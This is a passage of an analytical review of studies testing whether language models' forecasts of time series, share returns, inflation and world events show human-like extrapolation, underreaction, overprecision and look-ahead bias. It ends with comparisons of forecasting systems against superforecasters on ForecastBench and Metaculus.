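| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.1 | 33 | 27 | 35 |
| 1 | −0.260 | 0 | no fixed value | no fixed value | 164 |

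When the persistence is 0, the best forecast is always 0, yet the model's forecasts varied almost as much as the series. Its forecasts also varied almost as much as the series in the next four rows. A model that mostly repeated the latest value would produce forecasts like these. If all the variation came from following the latest value, perceived persistence in the first row would be about 0.94, roughly twice the 0.45 that Afrouzi and colleagues measured in people. The 0.94 is an upper limit, because some of the variation may have been unrelated to the latest value.

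The right forecast for a random walk is "no change". The model's b of −0.260 means that it wasn't just repeating the latest value. It may have extended the latest rise or fall, or its forecasts may have been erratic, and b is consistent with either.

The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. Gao and colleagues asked the model to predict the change from the latest value, to imitate how people reading a chart start from the last point and judge where the line will go next. The model's forecasts might have stayed closer to the average if the prompt had asked for the level instead.

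### Larger models that come close to the truth

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment on six models and found almost no bias in three of them. They showed the models charts, as Afrouzi and colleagues had done with people. They generated 100 random series for each level of persistence, and a model made five rounds of forecasts for each series.

The six models were a larger and a smaller one from each of three developers. When forecasting the next value, the larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had a perceived persistence close to the true persistence at every level. For the smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash), perceived persistence was too high and, as with people, the gap was widest when the true persistence was low.

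The larger models did worse when forecasting five periods ahead. Their forecasts then also implied too much persistence, especially in series that had little. The way the researchers calculated perceived persistence makes this error look more serious than it is. A forecaster who believes the persistence is 0.6 expects 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of today's deviation to remain after five periods, so the researchers took the fifth root of the slope to recover the perceived persistence. Suppose the true persistence is 0.2, the latest value is 10, and a model forecasts 0.8 for five periods ahead when the right answer is almost exactly 0. Its perceived persistence is then 0.6, three times the true value, but its forecast is wrong by less than one unit in a series where the noise has a standard deviation of 20.

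The other setback is harder to explain. The larger models' forecasts for the next period became more biased when the models were told that the series followed a fixed AR(1) process and were given the formula without the values of μ and ρ. The same information made no discernible difference to people. Bini and colleagues suggest that extra information can overload a model even when it is useful, but this experiment doesn't test that explanation against others.

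They also asked the models ten questions psychologists have used to reveal mistaken beliefs. One well-known question is whether a large or a small hospital will have more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. The answer is the small one, because small samples vary more. People who miss this also tend to read too much into a short run of data, which can lead them to extrapolate. Each model answered every question 100 times. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right most of the time on all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on two.

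But these questions and their answers have appeared in textbooks for decades, so the larger models may simply remember them better. The forecasting experiment is better evidence of how a model handles data, because nobody can have published the next value of a randomly generated series.

### Demand forecasts in stable and unstable markets

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested whether models also underreact where people do. It repeated the demand-forecasting experiment of Kremer and colleagues with 11 models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the smallest of which had 3 billion parameters. The prompts gave each model the role of a manager, kept the original instructions as far as possible, and did not mention any human bias.

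All 11 models overreacted in the stable market and underreacted in the unstable one, as people do. The table compares the weight four of them gave to the latest surprise in demand with the right weight and the weight students gave it in the original study.

| Forecaster | Stable market | Unstable market | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right weight | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Students in the original study | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
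| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all four models react less than people, but the human weights they use for comparison, 0.59 and 0.89, are higher than those in the original study and in the two university replications that Katok and Hyndman described. Llama's weights are almost identical to those of the students in the original study, and Qwen's is slightly higher than theirs in the stable market. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 react less than people whichever of these human weights are used.

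GPT-4's weaker reaction brought it closer than the students to the right weight in the stable market. In the unstable market, though, it moved its forecast only a third of the way towards the latest figure, when it should have moved nearly all the way. Three of the four models also changed their behaviour less between the two markets than the students did, so by this measure they show more system neglect than people.

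The reactions may also have been weak because each simulated participant kept its earlier questions and answers in the prompt, so the model could see its previous forecasts and stay close to them. The experiment also doesn't show that a set of model answers can substitute for a group of people's answers. Across the nine business experiments that Zhang and colleagues repeated, models often got the direction of an effect right, but the spread of their answers differed from the spread of human answers.

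### Ranking shares from anonymous returns

Chen and colleagues entered GPT-4o in 1,283 of the weekly Forcerank contests, which Da and colleagues had used to study how people rank shares. For each contest, the model received a grid of the ten shares' returns over the past 12 weeks, without names or dates, and ranked the shares from best to worst.

GPT-4o relied heavily on the latest week's returns. If one share's return that week was five percentage points higher than another's, GPT-4o ranked it about 1.9 places higher, compared with 0.6 places for people. The same gap one week earlier raised a share's rank by only about 0.15 places for GPT-4o and 0.12 for people. The latest week had 13 times the influence of the week before for GPT-4o. For people, the published coefficients give a ratio of about 5.5, although the paper's text gives 3.

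In the same contests, the latest week's return, on which GPT-4o mainly based its rankings, had no detectable relationship with the next week's return. Returns from two to four weeks back tended to reverse slightly. A share that had done five points better in one of those weeks went on to earn about 0.15 to 0.2 points less.

A ranking can't show how strongly a forecaster extrapolates, though, because someone who expects 1% of last week's lead to continue will put the shares in the same order as someone who expects 90% to continue. Chen and colleagues found that the shares' return rankings in the past 12 weeks explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings. Almost all of that came from the latest week, so the model more or less sorted the shares by last week's return.

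Gao and colleagues filled this gap by asking a model for numerical forecasts of share returns. Qwen3-32B made almost 52,000 forecasts of the next month's return for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, covering 2016 to 2024. When a share's latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast was 3.9 points higher. The actual return the next month was about 0.5 points lower on average, which could be chance. This error is large for anyone who uses the forecasts themselves and not only how they rank the shares.

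One weakness of the comparison with the Forcerank users is that they could read the news, while GPT-4o saw only past returns. It's therefore not surprising that past returns explained far more of GPT-4o's rankings. Chen and colleagues partly dealt with this by adding facts about each company to the prompt, such as its size, profits and share price relative to earnings, but the weight on the latest week hardly changed.

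The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o might have remembered how the shares performed. They created 1,892 new contests, some from 2023, which the model's training data covered, and some from 2024, after the training data ended. The model gave the latest week about the same weight in both years, though slightly more in 2024. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain that weight, and remembering the outcomes would in any case have improved the rankings.

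The evidence that following GPT-4o's rankings would lose money is much weaker. Shares that it ranked higher earned slightly less the next week, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The difference was statistically significant only when Chen and colleagues gave the model 24 weeks of returns and adjusted for other characteristics of the companies. Even then, returns were lower by less than 0.01% a day for each place higher in the ranking.

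### Changing the label, the format and the process

Experience with the stock market can't fully explain this behaviour. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same numbers but described them as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows, and the model put almost the same weight on the latest period (39.5 on their scale, compared with 38.8 for returns). A careful forecaster would ask whether changes in cash flow persist more than share returns do before weighting the two alike.

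The length of the return history made more difference. The latest week had 13 times the influence of the week before when the prompt contained 12 weeks of returns, but 3.5 times when it contained 24. Chen and colleagues also summarised the pattern as a constant rate of decay. Each week had 7% of the weight of the following week with 12 weeks of data and 27% with 24 weeks, almost the same as the 28% they estimated for people. GPT-4o's extreme reliance on the latest week therefore seems to be specific to one kind of prompt.

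When GPT-4o was given charts of each share's price instead of a grid of returns, the latest week mattered less relative to earlier weeks, with only about 1.3 times the influence of the week before. The model still favoured recent winners, but past returns explained only about 2% of the variation in these rankings, compared with 35% when it had the numbers. It may have misread some of the charts.

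Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the stock market's monthly returns for the past 12 months and asked whether the market would go up, stay the same or go down over the next six months. In the most revealing variation, they replaced the real returns with simulated ones whose persistence ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. When persistence is negative, a bad month tends to follow a good one.

The right answer depends heavily on the persistence. Suppose the latest return is one point above average. If the persistence is 0.9, the total of the next six monthly returns should be about 4.2 points above average. If it is 0, the total should be average, and if it is −0.9, about 0.2 points below. Yet the latest return influenced GPT-4o's answers almost equally in all three cases, by 6.6, 6.4 and 5.9 on the researchers' scale.

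Chen and colleagues describe this as similar to human behaviour because the model overreacts more when the series is less persistent. Any forecaster who ignored persistence altogether would show the same pattern, since the right reaction shrinks as persistence falls while the forecaster's stays the same. People do adjust for persistence, though by too little, whereas GPT-4o overreacted on this test without adjusting.

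That result calls for caution for two reasons. Twelve values are too few to estimate persistence well, although a series that alternates between good and bad months should be easy to tell from one that stays high or low for most of a year. The model also had only three possible answers, so it could not express a slightly stronger or weaker expectation.

### Gains, losses and two kinds of chart

GPT-4o also differed from people in how it weighted gains and losses. Among Forcerank users, a loss in the latest week lowered a share's ranking by nearly twice as much as a gain of the same size raised it. GPT-4o gave slightly more weight to the latest week's gains than to its losses, and the difference grew to about 50% with 24 weeks of data. The model tended to give losses more weight, as people do, only for returns from further back.

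Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and people responded differently to how the same data were drawn. In a 2019 study by Glaser, Iliewa and Weber, people who saw past returns as a bar chart expected lower returns than people who saw the price as a line. GPT-4o's forecasts for the next month were instead about 1.8 percentage points higher with the return bars than with the price line. People also gave more optimistic answers when asked for a return rather than a price, while the wording had little effect on the model's forecasts.

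These differences matter when using a model in place of human subjects, because a model that overreacts as people do on average may still respond differently to the details. They also mean that a correction designed for people may not work on a model.

### Ranges for share returns

To test whether GPT-4o was overprecise, Chen and colleagues chose 50 months between 1926 and 2023 and ten shares for each month. They gave the model up to ten years of each share's monthly returns and had it produce an expected return for the next month, along with a low and a high figure defined as in the survey of chief financial officers.

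The actual return fell inside the model's range 69.3% of the time rather than 80%. This is much better than the executives' 36%, but the executives were forecasting the whole market a year ahead and were not given ten years of returns with the question. A fairer comparison is a simple rule that uses the same data as the model. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of each share's past returns contained the outcome 78.0% of the time.

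GPT-4o's ranges were too narrow mainly at the top. Its average low figure was close to the historical one, but its average high figure was a gain of 10.3%, compared with 14.1% in the data. As a result, 19.3% of returns were above the high figure and 11.4% were below the low one. Individual shares occasionally make very large gains, and the model's ranges covered too few of them. Because shares tend to rise and fall together, the 50 months contain less independent evidence than the number of shares suggests, but the percentile rule did better over the same months.

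GPT-4o gave wider ranges when the researchers asked for 90% or 98% confidence instead of 80%, though the ranges were still narrower than the historical data implied. In this respect it did better than people in an earlier study by Hartzmark and Sussman, whose ranges changed little with the level of confidence.

Despite these low ceilings, the model's expected returns were too high. Its average forecast for the next month was 2.0%, while the average return in the data it saw was 1.38%. It almost never forecast a loss. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the answers averaged 4.11%, which compounds to more than 60% a year. GPT-4o's forecasts exceeded the historical average by the most when that average was low, so extrapolation doesn't explain why they were too high.

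### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether models extrapolate too much. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B overreacted, three larger models barely did on the same kind of series, and GPT-4 reacted too little to changes in an unstable market. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

Bini and colleagues provide the best evidence that model size matters, because all six of their models saw charts of the same kinds of series. But the developers have not published the sizes of most of these models, so the split by size relies partly on unofficial estimates. GPT-4o counts as smaller, though it is newer than GPT-4 and scored higher on a broad test of knowledge. Size also doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed recent returns at least as strongly as GPT-4o did when Chen and colleagues asked them about the direction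 of the stock market.

The forecast horizon may partly explain that. The question about the market covered the next six months, and the larger models that Bini and colleagues tested also overestimated persistence when they forecast five periods ahead. But GPT-4o's share rankings and Qwen3-32B's forecasts were for the next week, month or period, so the horizon can't explain those results.

The format of the data may also explain the difference. The three accurate models received charts, while Qwen3-32B received numbers. GPT-4o also relied much less on the latest week when it had charts. But charts alone don't remove the bias, because the smaller models received them too and still overreacted. To separate the effects of format and size, a researcher would need to give one large model the same artificial series both as numbers and as a chart.

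The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. GPT-4's perceived persistence was close to the truth in one experiment, but its forecasts moved only a third of the way towards new demand figures in another. Both results can be correct, because perceived persistence can look right in a highly persistent series even when the forecaster adjusts too slowly.

The type of data seems to matter less, at least for GPT-4o, which extrapolated from real returns, simulated returns and numbers labelled as cash flows. Instructions in the prompt can weaken the bias, but they didn't remove it in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues.

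### Reasoning and statistical tools

A model that reasons at length before answering might detect that a series has no persistence, but the little evidence available is not encouraging. Chen and colleagues put their stock market question to two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the early o1-preview. The weight on the latest month was 8.9 for o1-preview and 12.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 9.2 for GPT-4o. This was only one task, with three possible answers, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left reasoning models out of their experiment.

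All the models in these experiments are also older than those that Wang and colleagues tested on world events, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The newest models are far more capable in mathematics, so their forecasts may not imply the same persistence in a series as those of GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B.

None of these experiments tested a model that could run statistical code. Such a model could avoid much of the error on a long artificial series if it recognized that the question calls for a calculation, because the standard statistical method that Afrouzi and colleagues fitted to 40 past values came close to the true persistence. With only 12 past returns, even the right calculation would leave a lot of uncertainty. A good forecast would stay close to the long-run average, which is hard to estimate from so few returns.

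## Economic expectations that models form from news and survey roles

Economic forecasters usually read about wage deals, elections and oil prices as well as studying the numbers. A model might extrapolate less from text than from numbers, because an article can explain why a trend is about to end, or it might extrapolate more, because newspapers write so much about recent events.

Some researchers ask a model for its own economic forecast, while others ask it to answer as a particular person would, such as a bank's chief economist or a tenant in the Midlands. The best role-played answer is the one that person would have given, mistakes included, rather than the one closest to the outcome. If pensioners overestimate inflation, a model that imitates them well will overestimate it too, even if its own forecast would have been accurate. Only a model's own forecasts are therefore direct evidence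 of its own bias.

### Expectations from newspaper headlines

In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Bybee (2023) asked a model for its own expectations. He drew 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles a month from 1984 to 2021 and gave their headlines, one at a time, to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT. For each headline, he asked whether the news would increase or decrease a quantity such as the S&P 500, consumer prices or industrial production. The model could answer "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain", and it added a short explanation.

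Bybee then combined the answers for each month or quarter into a balance:

balance = (increases − decreases) ÷ (increases + decreases)

If 60 headlines produce "increase", 40 produce "decrease" and 200 produce "uncertain", the balance is (60 − 40) ÷ (60 + 40) = 0.2. Over the whole period, 15% of the answers about the S&P 500 were "increase" and 27% were "decrease", a balance of about −0.28, yet the index rose more than twentyfold. The level of the balance is therefore a poor forecast, and Bybee studied its movements instead.

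Those movements resembled the movements in human surveys. The balance correlated at 0.35 with the monthly averages of a weekly survey of individual investors and at 0.59 with a quarterly survey of chief financial officers. The human surveys that Greenwood and Shleifer compared had an average correlation of 0.43 with one another.

The balance also tended to be high after the market had risen. Its correlation with the previous year's return was 0.32 over the months covered by the investor survey, compared with 0.17 for the investors. Over the shorter period of the executives' survey, the correlations were 0.12 for the model and 0.08 for the executives, and either could be due to chance. Returns tended to be lower after a high balance, as they are after high human expectations. Bybee later added *New York Times* headlines going back to 1900 and built a measure of the errors in the model's expectations.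 This measure had the same relationship with past and future returns.

This is weaker evidence of extrapolation than the tests on number series, because the model saw each headline on its own and never saw past returns. Newspapers probably print more good news when the market has been rising, so even a program that only sorted headlines into good and bad would produce a balance that followed the market. An earlier draft, Bybee's *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), acknowledges this. The model reacted to headlines in the same way throughout, so extrapolation could explain the results only if the news already contained it.

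The wording of the question matters too. A 1989 headline reported that American companies would get wider access to Japan's mobile phone market. GPT-3.5 answered that this would increase the S&P 500 because it gave those companies room to grow. That is a reasonable answer about the effect of the news, but a mistake as a forecast of returns after publication, since traders who read the headline would already have pushed prices up. In a talk for Chicago Booth, Bybee says that the model's explanations often left this out, and he suggests that this is one source of its errors.

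Chaudhry (2025), in *Bybee 2025 Discussion*, points out that the correlation with past returns could arise because the model responds to reports of rising share prices, or to the rising profits that often accompany them. He suggests separating the two with headlines that describe high returns and weak profits, or the reverse. He also suggests giving the model celebrity gossip, which is unrelated to the economy, and removing the "uncertain" option. The answers would show how optimistic the model is before it reads any relevant news.

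### Whose underreaction?

Bybee also reports that the model underreacts when forecasting the wider economy, as professional forecasters do. He compared the balance with 13 series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its correlation was only 0.07 with the level of the professionals' average forecasts but 0.26 with their revisions, which makes sense because headlines describe what is new.

He then tested whether the balance predicted the professionals' errors, leaving out two series on government spending where the balance and the revisions were not clearly related. Across the other 11 series, the correlation between the balance and the errors (the outcome minus the forecast) was 0.14. For example, when the balance for industrial production was high, production tended to exceed the professionals' forecast. Their average forecast therefore did not fully reflect the news in the headlines.

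This result shows that the professionals underreacted as a group, but it doesn't show that the model did. Testing that would require comparing the model's own forecast errors with its own revisions, and a balance of 0.2 has no measurable error because it doesn't forecast a particular growth rate. If anything, the result counts in the model's favour, because its answers contained information that the average professional forecast had missed.

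### Playing a professional forecaster

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) used public information about the survey's participants, such as their education, job and employer, to write a profile of each one. They then had GPT-4o mini forecast more than 20 economic variables in the role of each participant, for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. The prompt included the economic data available at the time, the median forecasts from past surveys, and an instruction to ignore anything that happened later.

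This design falls between asking the model to imitate people and asking for its own forecast. The prompt gives the model the role of someone trying to be accurate, so the researchers could compare its answers with both the human forecasts and the outcomes.

The simulated forecasts were close to those of the human professionals and often more accurate. For real GDP and unemployment, they were more accurate in 63% to 81% of the surveys. Their average error for the three-month Treasury bill rate a year ahead was 1.15 percentage points, compared with 1.21 for the professionals. The model had no clear advantage when it estimated the current quarter.

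Some of the resemblance probably comes from the human forecasts in the prompt. Hansen and colleagues removed the inputs one after another and measured how much the errors for real GDP grew:

| What the prompt still contained | Increase in error for real GDP |
|---|---|
| Economic data and past median forecasts, but no personal profile | 4% to 15% |
| Past median forecasts only | 8% to 37% |
| None of these | 53% to 757% |

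Past human forecasts were enough to preserve most of the model's accuracy, much as market prices were for the models on ForecastBench. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the model extracts useful information from those forecasts. But they didn't include a prompt with economic data and no human forecasts in the comparison, so we can't tell how well the model would have done with the data alone.

The interest rate forecasts are the most interesting for studying extrapolation. After the financial crisis, US short-term rates stayed near zero for years. The professionals kept forecasting that rates would rise within a year, while the simulated forecasters predicted near-zero rates until the Federal Reserve started raising them in 2015. We can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the model extended the recent past or remembered what happened, because either would produce this pattern.

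### Playing a household

Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, tested a model that could not have seen the outcome in training. They simulated the Bank of England's February 2023 household survey, conducted when UK inflation was 9.2%, using a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021, before prices surged. They also asked the model a set of questions to check that it had no information about later events.

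Each prompt told the model to pretend to be a person with the age, sex, income, housing, education and region of a real respondent. It also gave recent price rises of 17% for food, 88% for energy and about 5% for most other things. The model then chose from the survey's list of answers. The table compares its answers with those of the real respondents. The spread is the standard deviation, in percentage points.

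| Inflation over | Average, people | Average, model | Spread, people | Spread, model | Spread, model with more randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past 12 months | 8.6% | 10.8% | 4.9 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| The next year | 5.1% | 6.3% | 4.8 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| A year, two years ahead | 3.8% | 5.7% | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| A year, five years ahead | 3.9% | 5.4% | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

*Calculated from the results of Anesti and colleagues.*

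The simulated households' expectations for the next year had less than half the spread of real households' expectations, even though each prompt described a different person. The researchers could widen the spread by raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. But the spread was still too narrow, and some of the simulated people now said that prices had fallen over the past year.

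The model was also poor at predicting which people would give high answers. At the lowest temperature, the correlation between a simulated person's answer and the real person's answer was never above 0.07. Real respondents aged 55 to 64 put current inflation about five points higher than otherwise similar respondents aged 16 to 24, while the model's answers for the older group were about 0.4 points lower than for the younger one. A researcher who used the simulated survey to study disagreement between households would therefore reach wrong conclusions, even where the averages were close to the real ones.

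The averages are more informative about extrapolation. When Anesti and colleagues left the price rises out of the prompt, the model's average answer was between 3.1% and 3.2% for every period. Including them raised its estimate of current inflation by 7.6 percentage points, its forecast for the next year by 3.0 points and its forecast for five years ahead by 2.3 points. In the model's forecasts, about 40% of the initial increase remained after one year and 30% after five. If the increase had shrunk to 40% of its previous size every year, only 1% would have remained after five.

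The model therefore expected inflation to fall quickly at first and then hardly at all. Afrouzi and colleagues found a similar pattern when people forecast artificial series: recent values seemed to distort their estimate of the long-run average. The real households didn't make this mistake to the same extent, and expected inflation to return to roughly the range recorded in earlier surveys.

The model was playing a role, so its answers don't clearly show its own bias. Accurate imitation can't explain the high long-run expectations, since the real households didn't share them. But the model may have relied on a stereotype of households as worried about prices, and its own forecast might have been lower.

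### What models remember about the economy

Anesti and colleagues chose an old model because newer ones gave very different answers. They asked a series of OpenAI models the question about current inflation without giving them any prices. The average answer rose by about three percentage points with each later year of release. It rose even among models whose training data officially ended in September 2021, perhaps because human raters who had lived through the inflation surge influenced their later training.

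Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall*, tested how accurately Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall US economic statistics. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation. The typical error was much larger for GDP growth, at 1.1 points, and industrial production growth, at 2.6 points. Its recalled figures reflected recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter movements.

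Those recalled figures also mixed first releases with later revisions. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after the first release, while a forecaster at the time had only the early figures. When Crane and colleagues asked for the first release, the answers were best described as about two thirds first release and one third revised figure. If growth was first reported as 1% and later revised to 3%, this mix would give about 1.7%. A simulated forecaster who starts from 1.7% already has part of a revision that real forecasters had not yet seen.

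The model's memory of one quarter may also have contained information about the next. Crane and colleagues asked the model for each quarter's growth and told it not to use later data. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, its answer was about 0.16 points higher when growth in the following quarter turned out one point higher than professionals had expected. This relationship appeared only after the researchers controlled for current and past growth and for the professionals' forecast, and they describe it as preliminary.

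The model was unreliable about publication dates as well. For each day in a 60-week period, the researchers asked it which month's figures were the latest available for 13 well-known series. On 20% of the days, most of its answers for at least one series cited figures that had not yet come out. It also cited old figures after new ones had come out.

Crane and colleagues asked the model to forecast the next quarter as if it were living in the past. For 1995 to 2019, these forecasts were only modestly less accurate than its answers when it could use everything it knew, and they were about as good as the professionals' forecasts or somewhat better. One would expect forecasting unemployment to be much less accurate than remembering it. The researchers suspect that knowledge of the future improves the forecasts while poor recall of the figures makes them worse, so the two faults partly cancel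 out.

### A fake-date test, step by step

Economists often try to prevent look-ahead bias by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to check whether the model obeys. They applied it to three models that anyone can download: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. For November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, the test works like this:

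1. The first prompt is dated 15 November 2008. It gives the latest US figures: an interest rate of 1%, annual growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. It tells the model to use no other knowledge of the world after 15 November 2005 and asks for the interest rate in one year's time.
2. The second prompt contains the same three figures and the same 2005 limit but is dated 15 February 2030. It also asks for the interest rate in one year's time.
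3. The researchers run each prompt 100 times.
4. They compare the two sets of forecasts by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 80% of the forecasts in one set are 1% or lower and only 30% are in the other, the gap at that point is 50 percentage points.
5. They shuffle all 200 forecasts into two random groups 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

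All three models gave lower forecasts for the real 2008 date than for the fake 2030 one, and the same was true when the researchers asked about inflation and growth. A model that followed the instruction would have had the same information in both cases, so its two sets of forecasts should have been similar. The models mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession when the date was 2008, but put more weight on the risk of rising inflation when it was 2030.

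The figures for May 2021 were similar, with an interest rate of 0%, growth of 0.4% and inflation of 4.2%. Here the growth forecasts were higher for the real date than for the fake one, because the models associated the real date with the recovery from the pandemic. Given similar figures, the forecasts became more pessimistic in one case and more optimistic in the other, and both were right about the direction of the economy. Testing for extrapolation on these dates would therefore make the models appear good at spotting turning points.

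Eliseev and Seleznev repeated the test for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and all three models failed it for all three variables. The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

A failed test doesn't prove that a model used the outcome. In the 2008 example, it may have used events between 2005 and November 2008, which a real forecaster would also have known about. The researchers therefore ran a second version with the limit set to the forecast date. The models failed again, but this could be because they knew more about the real period than the three figures in the prompt. Sometimes a model's explanation shows that it did use later information. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 Instruct mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

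The models might also respond to a date for some unrelated reason. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for different future dates, all in periods no model could know anything about. These forecasts usually differed much less than forecasts for real dates differed from those for fake ones. Exceptions included some of Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the season.

### Which findings survive

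In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue that conclusions about forecasting from text are valid only if the model's training data don't overlap with the test data. By that standard, Hansen and colleagues haven't established that their simulated professionals are more accurate than human ones. Hansen and colleagues argue that memory doesn't explain the result, because the model was bad at recalling the actual figures. When they asked it to recall real GDP, its errors were 38 times as large as when it estimated the current quarter from the data in the prompt. But a model that can't reproduce the exact level of GDP could still have learned from its training data that there was a deep recession. In forecasts for 2024, after the training data ended, the median human was often more accurate than the median simulated forecaster, while the best simulated forecaster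 generally had smaller errors than the best human. Four quarters are too few to show which group is better.

Bybee's results on share returns hold up better. Memory of the outcomes would make a model more accurate, so it can't easily explain why high expectations came before low returns. Memory could explain the resemblance to surveys, since the training data may describe how investors felt at the time. But when Bybee used headlines from after September 2021, the correlation with the investor survey was 0.46 over 79 weeks, at least as high as before. In the earlier draft, he also found that the model's economic expectations were related to the professionals' revisions but hardly at all to the outcomes. The newer headlines cover only about 18 months, too short a period to test whether high expectations still come before low returns.

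Prior knowledge of the inflation surge also cannot explain the high long-run inflation expectations and narrow spread of answers in Anesti and colleagues' simulation, because the model's training data ended before the surge. But both findings come from one episode in one country, and the model is now several generations old.

Even with better control of memory, the claim that models underreact to economic news would be hard to test. A researcher would need a model's own numerical forecasts, updated every quarter, for a period after its training data end. Two years of waiting would produce only eight quarterly outcomes for each series.

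## How well calibrated model forecasts of world events are

Forecasting tournaments cover hundreds of different events at once, from elections and wars to share prices, so they can collect enough outcomes without taking years. They also avoid look-ahead bias because their questions are about the future. In 2026 the best forecasting systems matched strong human forecasters in two of the main tournaments, though neither tournament tests directly for extrapolation bias.

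### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and data such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples from September 2025, including whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of that month and whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030. A forecaster's overall score is the average of its scores on the two halves.

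In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

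Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions by May. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that models may have an advantage on these questions because much of the work is looking up data and checking how often something has happened before. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events, but Cassi's system now ranked above the superforecasters on those as well.

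The human forecasts are much older than the systems. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made them on 21 July 2024, and by August 2026 outcomes were known for 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions. Market and dataset questions each count for half of the score, so the 57 market questions affect the human score as much as the 521 dataset questions.

The AI systems answered later questions than the superforecasters did, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, and a lower result is better. The superforecasters averaged 0.083 on questions where the market averaged 0.100, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.017. Cassi's system has −0.022. With so few human forecasts, luck could easily account for the difference of 0.005.

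The published Brier Index adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, so it changes when harder questions enter the pool. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. A system's August score therefore isn't comparable with the superforecasters' April score.

### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after the announcement. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't dispute the facts behind its main criticisms. The human baseline is two years old, and the forecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment considers discussion and updating essential, and cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals.

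It also questions the benchmark's division into market and dataset questions. Whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record counts as a market question, yet anyone can approach it with a table of past temperatures. An earlier article, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time. Developers also now know which sources the dataset questions come from and can tune their systems to them.

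Most of these objections suggest that the superforecasters could have scored better, but don't cast doubt on the systems' own accuracy. A new round of human forecasts would settle some of the objections. The Forecasting Research Institute announced one for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus collects new human forecasts for FutureEval, its series of tournaments for forecasting systems, which it calls bots. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past results, answered 99 of the bots' questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

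Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions in the tournament. It combined their forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions, and did the same for the professionals. The score on each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

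| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
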